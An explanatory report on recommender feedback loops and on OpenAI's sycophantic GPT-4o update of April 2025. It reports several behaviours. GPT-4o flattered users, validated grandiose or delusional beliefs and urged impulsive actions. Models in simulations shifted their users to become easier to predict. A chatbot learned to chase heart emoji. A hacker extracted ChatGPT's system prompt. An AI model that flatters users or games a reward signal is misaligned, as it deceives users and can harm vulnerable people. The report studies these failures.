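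Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests degenerate if their distance from the starting point grows without limit. In weak degeneracy, the interests keep passing any given limit but may return in between. In strong degeneracy, they eventually pass any limit and stay beyond it. The weak form requires only that there be some level above which the interest always has a chance of rising and below which it always has a chance of falling. The strong form also requires that each change in interest have a maximum size and that an interest already far from zero keep moving outward on average. Under these conditions, a recommender that keeps showing an item forever can affect only how fast the user's interest in it degenerates.

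To see what affects the speed of degeneration, the team compared five recommenders. One chose items at random. An "oracle" was given the user's exact current interests and showed the five highest, while an "optimal oracle" was given the interests that would grow fastest. The other two were bandit algorithms, which explore as well as learn from clicks. Degeneration was fastest with the optimal oracle, followed by the ordinary oracle, the two bandits and the random recommender. With every recommender except the random one, the items shown and the user's top interests soon narrowed to the same five.

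Accuracy speeds up the feedback loop because an accurate model shows people their favourites. They usually click on these, and each click strengthens the preference the model has just detected. A less accurate model shows some items that people ignore. Engineers who improve click prediction may therefore also speed up the loop without changing the objective.

Random exploration does not always slow degeneration. Adding a little noise to the oracle's rankings sped it up. Without noise, the oracle kept showing the five items the user had liked at the start, while a little noise led it to show others whose appeal grew faster. Larger amounts of noise steadily slowed degeneration, but even purely random recommendations did not stop it while the pool of items stayed fixed.

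A growing pool of items can stop degeneration. With a fixed pool, the recommender must keep showing at least one item indefinitely, but it can limit how often it shows each one if new items arrive at least in proportion to the number of rounds. In the simulations, growth at this rate stopped degeneration for the random recommender and both bandits, but not for either oracle. New items help only if the recommender shows them, and one that always picks the user's established favourites is unlikely to.

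All these results depend on the assumption that clicking on something makes people want more of it. Someone who has watched ten videos about baking bread may well want to watch something else, and then the same recommender would have nothing to amplify. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the real dynamics of users' interests are usually unknown. Their model also has only one user, whose interest in one item does not affect their interest in another.

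### Narrowing without a change of taste

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated the opposite case, in which users' tastes never change. Each of 100 users picks one item per round and never repeats a pick. The users have a good idea of what they will enjoy, but they also favour items near the top of the list. An item in tenth place has about 16 per cent of the pull it would have in first place.

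The team tested four common kinds of recommender, which ranked items by overall popularity, by the items' attributes, by what a user's friends had chosen, or by patterns in who had consumed what (matrix factorisation). For comparison, it also tested an ideal recommender that had perfect information about how much each user would enjoy each item.

The researchers measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number at least one had consumed. For example, two users who each consumed 50 items, 25 of them in common, would score one third. Some overlap is desirable because people with similar tastes should enjoy similar things, so the researchers looked for overlap beyond what the ideal recommender produced.

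When the recommenders were trained only once, similar users' choices became slightly too alike and then returned to the ideal level of similarity. When the recommenders were retrained every round on all the data so far, the choices kept growing more alike than was ideal, with no matching gain in enjoyment. The users who lost the most enjoyment tended to be those whose choices had become most like those of similar users.

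Users' tastes were fixed, so the growing overlap must have come from the record of their choices and the recommenders trained on it. Training a recommender only once is much like freezing the signal, and the excess overlap faded when the team did this. But the comparison is imperfect, because the systems trained once had 50 rounds of data from before any recommendations and the retrained ones had only ten, which also gave the systems trained once better initial evidence of what users liked.

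This kind of narrowing differs from the one in the DeepMind model, where each user ends up with a few strong interests that may be completely different from another user's. In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, users become more like one another. Public concern about recommenders dividing society corresponds to the narrowing in the DeepMind model. The narrowing in the simulation would give people more in common but somewhat disadvantage those with unusual tastes.

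### Shifting the audience to suit the predictions

If engineers judge a recommender by how well it predicts clicks, it can improve its score by making better predictions or by changing its users so they are easier to predict. The forecaster who could reduce the average error by making a coin more lopsided had the same two options. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learning system will exploit the second option.

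An ordinary learning algorithm adjusts a model to reduce its error on the current example. It does not reward the model for making later examples easier, so the incentive to change users exists but does not affect training. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive "hidden" and suspected that adding a second layer of training could reveal it. In population-based training, developers train many copies of a model in parallel and regularly replace the worst performers with copies of the best. A model that happens to have made its users more predictable will score well and be copied, even though the developers did not intend to reward that behavior.

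The first test of the idea was a task with two random quantities to predict. Both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the model guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. Ordinary training almost never found this trick, but population-based training with large populations often did. The measure of success was the same in both cases, and only the training method differed.

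They then built a simulated news site. Whenever the site puts an article at the top of the page, the reader's interest in that topic grows. Readers also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them. The site can therefore change both its readership and its readers' interests. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but the readership and its interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred rounds, usually only one type of reader was left. The extra change appeared only in models with an accuracy above 60 per cent. In weaker models, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training.

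Krueger and colleagues emphasise that they built the drift into the simulation, so the simulation is not evidence that real readers drift. It does show that the choice of training method can affect how strongly a system exploits such drift. One possible remedy is to move each model between several copies of the site so that it does not benefit from the changes it causes. This worked on the simple tests but not on the news site.

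The simulation also shows why real data can be hard to interpret. When moderate readers leave a site, its average reader becomes more extreme, even if nobody has changed their mind. A company that looks only at averages could wrongly conclude that the site had changed its readers' views, so researchers have to follow the same people over time.

### What real feeds show people

Real viewing histories mix what people wanted with what a site offered them. To separate the two, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used automated accounts that imitated real people. The researchers selected 125 viewing histories, most of them heavy in far-right videos, from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022.

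For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same evidence about their tastes. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three followed recommendations. One always chose the top video in the sidebar, one chose a random video from the sidebar, and one chose a random video from the homepage.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the bot that copied the real person. The gap was small for people who watched centrist news and large for the heaviest viewers of far-right material. Each extra far-right video in the first half widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003 on a partisanship scale with a standard deviation of 0.08, so thirty such videos would add roughly one standard deviation. The recommendations also did not become noticeably more extreme the longer the bots followed them.

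In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to watching moderate videos. After 30 to 40 moderate ones, the sidebar showed almost no far-right videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar.

These results are evidence against a "rabbit hole", in which YouTube leads people to ever more extreme videos. But they apply only to the period after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm and, by its own account, cut the time people spent watching borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70 per cent. If that is right, YouTube may have weakened a loop that existed earlier. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days. Because bots cannot acquire tastes, the experiment tests how YouTube responds to what people watch, but cannot show whether its recommendations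 change what they want to watch.

Other evidence on exposure is mixed. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) note that recent audits of YouTube have found very mild ideological narrowing and no extremist rabbit holes. Using 9,848 short stretches of viewing by 97 people, they tested what would happen if a language model reordered YouTube's suggestions to suit each user. A plain instruction to personalise the list made it more relevant but narrowed its ideological range. With two of the three language models, it also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up the list for people who had already watched some. Adding an instruction to diversify the list and demote such videos greatly reduced the problem.

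The result is consistent with the DeepMind team's argument that fitting recommendations more closely to a person's history can narrow what they see. But Ghasemian and colleagues reordered recorded lists only once, and nobody watched anything from the reordered lists, so the study measures just one step in a possible feedback loop.

A feed can also be slanted without narrowing around each user. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 100 posts that hundreds of users of X, formerly Twitter, would see in its algorithmic feed with the first 100 they would see in a chronological one. The algorithm made conservative posts about 20 per cent more common and liberal posts about 3 per cent more common. It showed 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations and 27 per cent more from political activists.

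For Democrats, the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent, but it also favoured activists from each user's own side. An audit of TikTok, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, also reports a Republican skew in what the app showed to bots. A constant skew may matter politically, but it is a self-reinforcing loop only if users' reactions make it grow.

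### Do slanted recommendations change minds?

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the second claim on a purpose-built copy of YouTube. Its four experiments, with 8,883 participants, studied opinions on gun control and the minimum wage. In the first three, each participant saw an opening video and then chose up to four more. After each video, a balanced system offered two videos from the same side of the issue and two from the other, while a slanted system offered three and one.

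The slanted system changed what people watched. It raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points, and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. It had little effect on their opinions, which the team measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The team had enough participants to reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, but most of the differences were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, on the minimum wage, where the slanted system made conservatives more conservative by 0.03, and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05.

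The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole idea directly. Participants watched a fixed series of videos that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme, and their opinions did not detectably differ between the two. Moderates did respond to whether the series was liberal or conservative, which suggests that the experiment could detect persuasion.

The sessions lasted an average of 23 minutes, compared with a median exposure of 101 seconds in similar experiments published in the same journal over ten years. But 23 minutes is short compared with years of using YouTube, and Liu and colleagues do not rule out slow effects or effects on a small, susceptible group.

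The slanted system was also a damped loop. If someone starts with a conservative video and then clicks at random, the next video has a 75 per cent chance of being conservative. That chance falls to 62.5, 56 and 53 per cent for the three videos after that. Each round halves the remaining lean away from an even split, so the loop gain is 0.5. Real participants favoured their own side by 4 to 5 points more than random clicking would, which would raise the gain somewhat but probably not above one. The experiment therefore shows that a moderately slanted system changes few minds in the short term, but not what a runaway system would do.

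Researchers working with Meta ran longer tests on Facebook and Instagram themselves during the 2020 US election and published the results in 2023. In one, they replaced some users' algorithmic feed with a chronological one. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this substantially changed the political content that users saw and reduced their activity, but it had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Another experiment found that posts from like-minded sources were common on Facebook, but found no evidence that exposure to them polarised users.

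In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) targeted a narrower kind of post than the earlier studies had, and found that the content of a feed can matter. They recruited 1,256 users of X in the summer of 2024 and had them install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four of them.

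Participants saw their normal feeds for three days. The extension then moved flagged posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds. A week later, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts were 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to about three years of change in American attitudes. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of roughly 0.2 to 4.1 points and 0.2 to 4.8 points.

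The experiment gives good evidence that posts affect feelings, which is one link in the loop. For the loop to close, colder feelings would also have to lead people to reward hostile posts, so that the algorithm shows more of them. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how often participants liked or reposted. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but the flagged ones drew no more than moderate political ones. An algorithm that maximises engagement might therefore favour political posts without favouring hostile ones over moderate ones. The study measured feelings only up to a day after the experiment, so it cannot show whether the effect lasted or grew.

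### Switching an algorithm on and off

The Meta experiment could show only what happens when people leave an algorithmic feed. Gauthier and colleagues also tested what happens when people switch to one. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active American users of X to use a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some of them.

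The table shows the effects in standard deviations. A shift of 0.12 would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| View that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
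| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Apart from the last row, all the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. The comparison for switching it off had about three times as many participants, so a shortage of participants does not explain the difference. The shift in opinions seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

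The accounts people followed may explain the asymmetry. Participants who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. A chronological feed, which mostly reflects whom a user follows, would have shown them 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than it showed participants who had stayed on the chronological setting. Participants who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they already followed, so its influence could continue after they stopped using it.

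This is the clearest return path in any of these field studies. The algorithm promotes a post, a user follows its author, and that follow changes what the user sees later. But a return path does not establish a gain above one. X's algorithm favoured conservative posts for users of both parties, and a constant tilt would produce the same result if users kept the accounts they had followed. Like Pólya's urn, a list of followed accounts could preserve an early deviation without enlarging it. To show amplification, the team would have needed evidence that the new follows led to still more follows of the same kind, but they measured the outcome only once.

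The asymmetry may also have arisen because people had chosen their original feeds, and those who had chosen the chronological one were older, better educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these differences and got similar results, but they cannot rule out unmeasured ones, such as a stronger desire for control. For most participants, they also relied on self-reports of having kept to the assigned feed.

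### Small effects or slow loops?

Sceptics can point out that the measured effects of recommenders are small compared with the dramatic warning. A strongly self-reinforcing loop on YouTube should make people's viewing more extreme over time. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite studies that followed real users for many months and found no such increase on average. These studies also found that people who watch radical videos on YouTube tend to visit similar material elsewhere. When the right-wing social network Parler shut down, its users largely found the same kind of content on other sites. This suggests that much of the demand comes from the users themselves, and that changing one platform's algorithm would do little to reduce it.

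Exposure is also a poor guide to belief. Piccardi and colleagues note that showing people more content from the other party reduced polarisation in some experiments and increased it in others. If opposing views sometimes provoke a backlash, a narrower feed could make some people less hostile.

Critics reply that the experiments are too short to detect a slow loop. Suppose one round of exposure shifts feelings by 2 points. If the loop gain is 0.1 and the exposure continues, the total shift eventually reaches about 2.2 points. If the gain is 0.9, it reaches 20. An experiment that measures only the first round would find a 2-point shift in both cases. A small short-term effect therefore neither establishes nor rules out the larger total.

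They also object that both the treatment and control groups live in a world that algorithms have already shaped. *Nature Asia*'s summary of the X experiment points out that earlier studies could not determine whether early exposure to an algorithm had already influenced people's views. The YouTube bot study has the same problem, because the real users' histories it uses to represent their own preferences may partly reflect years of earlier recommendations. Creators respond to algorithms too. If a recommender rewards angry videos, people will make more of them, and everyone's feed will change, including the control group's. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments, like nearly all research on YouTube, hold the supply of videos largely fixed.

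Critics can also cite experiments in which people left a platform. In a 2018 experiment that Gauthier and colleagues discuss, people who deactivated their Facebook accounts became less politically polarised. This fits the idea that an algorithm keeps influencing users through the accounts they follow, even after they switch it off. But deactivation also removes friends' posts, advertisements and arguments, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect was due to the recommender.

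The sceptics have the better evidence on sudden, large-scale radicalisation, at least on YouTube since 2019. Neither side has the evidence it needs on slow feedback loops. The experiment on X makes the critics' account more plausible, because it shows how an algorithm can have a lasting effect that researchers would miss if they only tested switching it off.

### An experiment that could decide it

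A decisive study would apply the Music Lab design to a recommender. A platform would randomly assign new users to many separate communities, each with its own copy of the recommender. Engineers would keep retraining the recommender on the community's clicks in half of the communities and train it only once in the rest. Each creator would also have to belong to a single community, so that the supply of content could respond. Researchers would survey all the users, including those who left, about their beliefs every few months for several years.

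The competing explanations predict different results. If the recommender amplifies its own effects, the retrained communities should move steadily away from the frozen ones, and communities that began alike may end up far apart. If the algorithm instead has a constant bias, it should push all the communities in the same direction, whether or not engineers retrain it. If users' own demand explains nearly everything, retraining should make little difference to what they believe. Comparing what people see with their survey answers would also show whether the loop changes their opinions or only what they see.

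Such a study would be expensive, and only a platform could run it. When a study compares communities, its sample size is the number of communities, so two would not be enough even if they had millions of users. The study would also raise ethical problems, since the researchers would be waiting to see whether some communities became more extreme.

A cheaper experiment would randomly assign new users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed when they join, and follow both groups for a few years. A gap in opinions that kept widening long after the first weeks would be evidence of a slow loop. This design would avoid the problem of studying people who had already chosen a feed and used it for years. But it would miss any loop that works through creators, because both feeds would draw on the same posts.

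## What happened with the GPT-4o update of April 2025?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model since May 2024. OpenAI had trained the new version partly on users' reactions, the kind of data recommender systems have long learned from, and withdrew it within days because the chatbot had begun to flatter people. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

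OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short and appeared on 29 April. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May with a timeline and a description of the training and the tests. Much of what else is known comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that the Khaleej Times reprinted. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymously.

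### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. In its release notes, OpenAI mentioned better problem-solving in science and mathematics, a change in when the model saves memories about a user, and "subtle changes to the way it responds", but did not mention user ratings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

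Users started complaining almost at once. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". In a screenshot described by Fortune, another user said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and the chatbot called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI said that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

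OpenAI monitored the update for two days and decided by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions the model reads before each conversation, which was a quick way to reduce the flattery because it required no retraining. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt before and after the changes. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reports that the old version included an instruction to try to "match the user's vibe", while the new one included an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". If the extracted text is genuine, the old instructions may have contributed to the problem, though OpenAI does not list them among the causes.

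On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back first, and paying users got it later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

### How OpenAI trained the update

The training followed the same broad steps as InstructGPT's. OpenAI trained a base model to imitate ideal answers written by people or existing models, then used reinforcement learning with several reward signals instead of one. OpenAI says its choice of signals takes into account, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (its published rules for its models' behaviour), and whether users like them. The signals and the weight given to each shape how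 the trained model behaves.

For each update, OpenAI tests many small changes separately and then combines them into one model. The April update included fresher data, changes to memory and better use of user feedback. For the last of these, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers. It had a sensible reason, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

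In an "early assessment", OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy". The company believed that the combination had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers, "likely amplifying the shift we saw". OpenAI did not say whether "amplifying" meant that the shift grew over several rounds of training or only that user feedback made it larger.

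Two changes that are harmless alone can do damage together. In an invented example, the primary signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If users' ratings make up 20 per cent of the total reward and the primary signal makes up the rest, the candid answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. A second change, moving 20 per cent of the weight to another signal that gives the same scores as users' ratings, would have the same result if tested alone. With both changes, the primary signal has only 60 per cent of the weight, and the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. The flattering answer wins whenever the other two signals together have more than a third of the weight.

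The example covers only changes to the reward. OpenAI did not explain how fresher data or a better memory could have weakened a reward signal. In some cases it had seen memory worsen the effects of sycophancy, but it had no evidence that memory "broadly increases it". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, predicted that memory would make flattery more effective, because the model would know what a particular user wanted to hear. This is plausible, but neither he nor OpenAI offered a measurement.

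In its first post, OpenAI had given a simpler explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. According to ISPR's *Perils of presence*, Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, also told Reddit users that the company had used signals such as thumbs-up with too little nuance.

### Why the checks did not stop the release

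OpenAI had put the update through several kinds of test before releasing it to everyone.

| Check | What it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
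| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model felt to experienced staff | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences between answers, and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |

None of the tests OpenAI required for release specifically measured sycophancy, although the company knew about the problem. Its Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". OpenAI was also researching related issues such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of its release process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

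The safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly looked for harm a malicious user might do with the model. They were less suited to finding harm to an ordinary user who wants an honest opinion and gets praise. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that, two weeks before the release, the Financial Times reported large cuts to the time and resources OpenAI gave to safety testing. But without a test for sycophancy, more time would have helped only if someone had used it to build one.

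The A/B test, which compared users of the new version with users of the old one, had a different weakness. OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. But it had just trained the model to earn better thumbs ratings, so the test could not show whether any increase in ratings came from better answers or from flattery.

Usage figures did not reveal the problem either. An advertising company may notice a bad feedback loop when its revenue falls. For ChatGPT, one of the closest equivalents was how often people came back, which had become an important measure inside OpenAI by April 2025. But people who tried the new version were more likely to return daily.

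The update had good test results, and the expert testers' unease was the only sign of a problem. OpenAI released it, and later described this as "the wrong call". The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight, since a company that stopped every release over a vague doubt would also hold back many improvements. Mowshowitz argues that a company should at least find out what is causing testers' unease before going ahead. In this case, a few dozen conversations in which testers proposed bad ideas might have been enough to find the cause.

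Accounts also differ on how vague the doubts were. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. A member of the team said the new version had felt off, and the Times describes it as too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem on Slack but did not record it as a formal test result. But if the employees are right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than its post suggests.

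### HH and GG

The Times also reported how OpenAI chose the update. Engineers created many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, then kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. In A/B tests of these versions, users preferred the answers of one known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees.

Training had already rewarded HH for answers that people liked, and OpenAI then picked it from several candidates partly because people liked it. Even if the candidates had differed in sycophancy only by chance, picking the best-rated one would have tended to favour a more sycophantic version.

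On the Monday after the release, OpenAI's ChatGPT teams met to work out what had gone wrong. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams concluded that the training had given too much weight to conversations users liked. OpenAI's public explanation was less definite and blamed several changes. The company could have tested each change by retraining the model without it and measuring how sycophantic the result was, but neither of its posts describes such an experiment.

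People liked HH in the A/B test but complained about it after the release. One possible reason is that a rating usually concerns a single answer, and a compliment that is pleasant at first may become irritating with repetition. This fits OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback. Another possible reason is that the people who complained on social media, whom the Times describes as OpenAI's "most vocal users", were not a random sample. Their complaints revealed a real fault, but do not show that most users disliked the update.

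The rollback did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG internally, and described its behaviour as "more balanced". But Altman had already written on Sunday that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", in a post quoted by BGR. The Times reported that GG was one of those updates. OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had improved the model's performance in mathematics, science and coding.

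GG had also been popular. According to the release notes, the only GPT-4o update in March came on the 27th, and early testers found it better at understanding what they meant. The update immediately took second place on LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by asking visitors which of two answers they prefer (Willison, 2025, *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*). A high rank there does not show whether a model flatters people.

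The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was fully in use for only about three days before the rollback began, so most of these conversations probably involved other versions. The cases do not establish that ChatGPT caused the crises, but they suggest that looking only at HH would be too narrow. GPT-4o remained the default model until August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with the less agreeable GPT-5, which dismayed some users.

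### Had OpenAI trained on user feedback before?

If GG was already too sycophantic, a reward signal first added in HH cannot fully explain the problem. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes a conversation from 1 March 2025, almost four weeks before GG's release. The plaintiff, who has bipolar disorder, told GPT-4o that he believed he was "the son of man", and it replied that he might be experiencing a "spiritual calling". This suggests that the model could behave this way before either update, but one conversation selected by the plaintiff's lawyers cannot show how often it did.

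Several readers of OpenAI's second post thought that the company had trained on thumbs ratings for the first time in April. This surprised Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, because OpenAI had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, read the post the same way and called the use of thumbs-up data risky. But in its first post, OpenAI said it uses thumbs ratings to teach its models in general. The two posts are compatible if OpenAI had used the ratings in some other way before making them a separate reward signal, but it has not said that it did.

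OpenAI had used other kinds of user feedback earlier. According to people involved in the training, GPT-4o had learned from side-by-side comparisons, in which ChatGPT showed users two answers and asked which they preferred, millions of times a day (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Wall Street Journal; reposted on a blog by Low, 2025, as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*). OpenAI internally called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

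One of these people said OpenAI first trained a language model to match users' preferences in the comparisons, then trained the chatbot to "max out the score" from that model. The first model is a standard reward model, except that it learns from the choices of ordinary users instead of paid raters. Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on this method hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena. Encouraged, engineers kept using user preferences in later updates, even though some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

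The Journal relied on unnamed sources, but its account fits what OpenAI had published. In its August 2024 release notes, OpenAI wrote that users "tend to prefer" a new GPT-4o update and that the team was experimenting with new research methods based partly on user feedback. The April update therefore seems to have strengthened an existing reliance on users' reactions.

### Three missing facts

Neither OpenAI's posts nor the two newspaper investigations reveal three facts about the training that would help explain the failure:

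- The weight of the thumbs signal. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether a small addition upset a delicate balance or a large one overwhelmed the other signals.
- The versions of GPT-4o that produced the rated answers. If the ratings came from answers by versions that OpenAI had already trained to please users, earlier training had shaped the data for the update. If they came mostly from older models, this effect would have been weaker.
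- The number of rounds in which OpenAI collected new reactions and trained on them again. By May 2025 it had released five major updates to GPT-4o, but it has not said how many of them used fresh feedback or how much.

The last two facts matter most for deciding whether the failure came from a self-reinforcing loop or from a reward that was wrong from the start.

Lawsuits may eventually reveal these facts, but the early filings rely heavily on material that was already public. In a complaint filed in June, the Florida Attorney General (2026) claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and makes all other allegations "upon information and belief". The Lines complaint quotes OpenAI's admission, in its first post, that GPT-4o's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". In October, eight more state attorneys general sued. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits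 Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they cite the sycophancy of some of OpenAI's models as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement. Proving that claim about OpenAI's motives would not require the court to establish which model versions had produced the ratings.

In June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about many subjects, including model sycophancy, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. A coalition of state attorneys general also requested information that month, and OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). The most useful documents investigators could demand would be the training recipes for GG and HH, with the weight of each reward signal and the dates of the ratings.

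## What do models learn when they are trained on user reactions?

Other developers and researchers have trained models on users' reactions and published more about the process than OpenAI has. Their accounts show what the models learned, and some also show whether the effect grew from one round of training to the next.

An early example comes from Chai Research, which runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team labelled replies as engaging or not based on users' behaviour, for example whether the user kept talking and did not ask for a different version. The team trained a small reward model on these labels, had the chatbot draft four replies to each message, and sent the one with the highest score. Conversations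 became up to 70 per cent longer, and retention of new users after 30 days rose by 30 per cent.

The results depended heavily on which user reaction the reward model predicted. A reward model that predicted whether the user would keep talking lengthened conversations by 24 per cent and raised retention by 12 per cent. One that predicted whether the user would accept the reply without asking for another lengthened conversations by only 4 per cent but raised retention by 25 per cent. Both reactions were proxies for engagement, but the two models scored different replies highly, and neither measured whether the conversations helped users.

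Chai's experiments did not complete a feedback loop, because the language model never changed. The team planned to complete the loop later with a "data fly-wheel" that would alternately retrain the language model and the reward model on the latest conversations.

### Hearts and goodbyes

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta retrained its Meta AI assistant using the heart emoji that people can attach to its messages. Users leave a heart on only about 0.1 per cent of messages, but the assistant has so many users that this still produces plenty of data. Hearts are also easy to interpret, and people who left more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the assistant a week or two later.

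The team trained a reward model on a million examples to estimate the chance that an answer would receive a heart. It predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average score it gave on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But it was poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones, so the team expected it to improve only tone and style.

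They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model. Each version wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the one that scored best, with a KL penalty to keep it near the original model. All three versions weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, both scored by reward models trained on paid annotators' judgments, and differed only in the weight on hearts. In the live test, each version answered at least a million user prompts.

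| Measure | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

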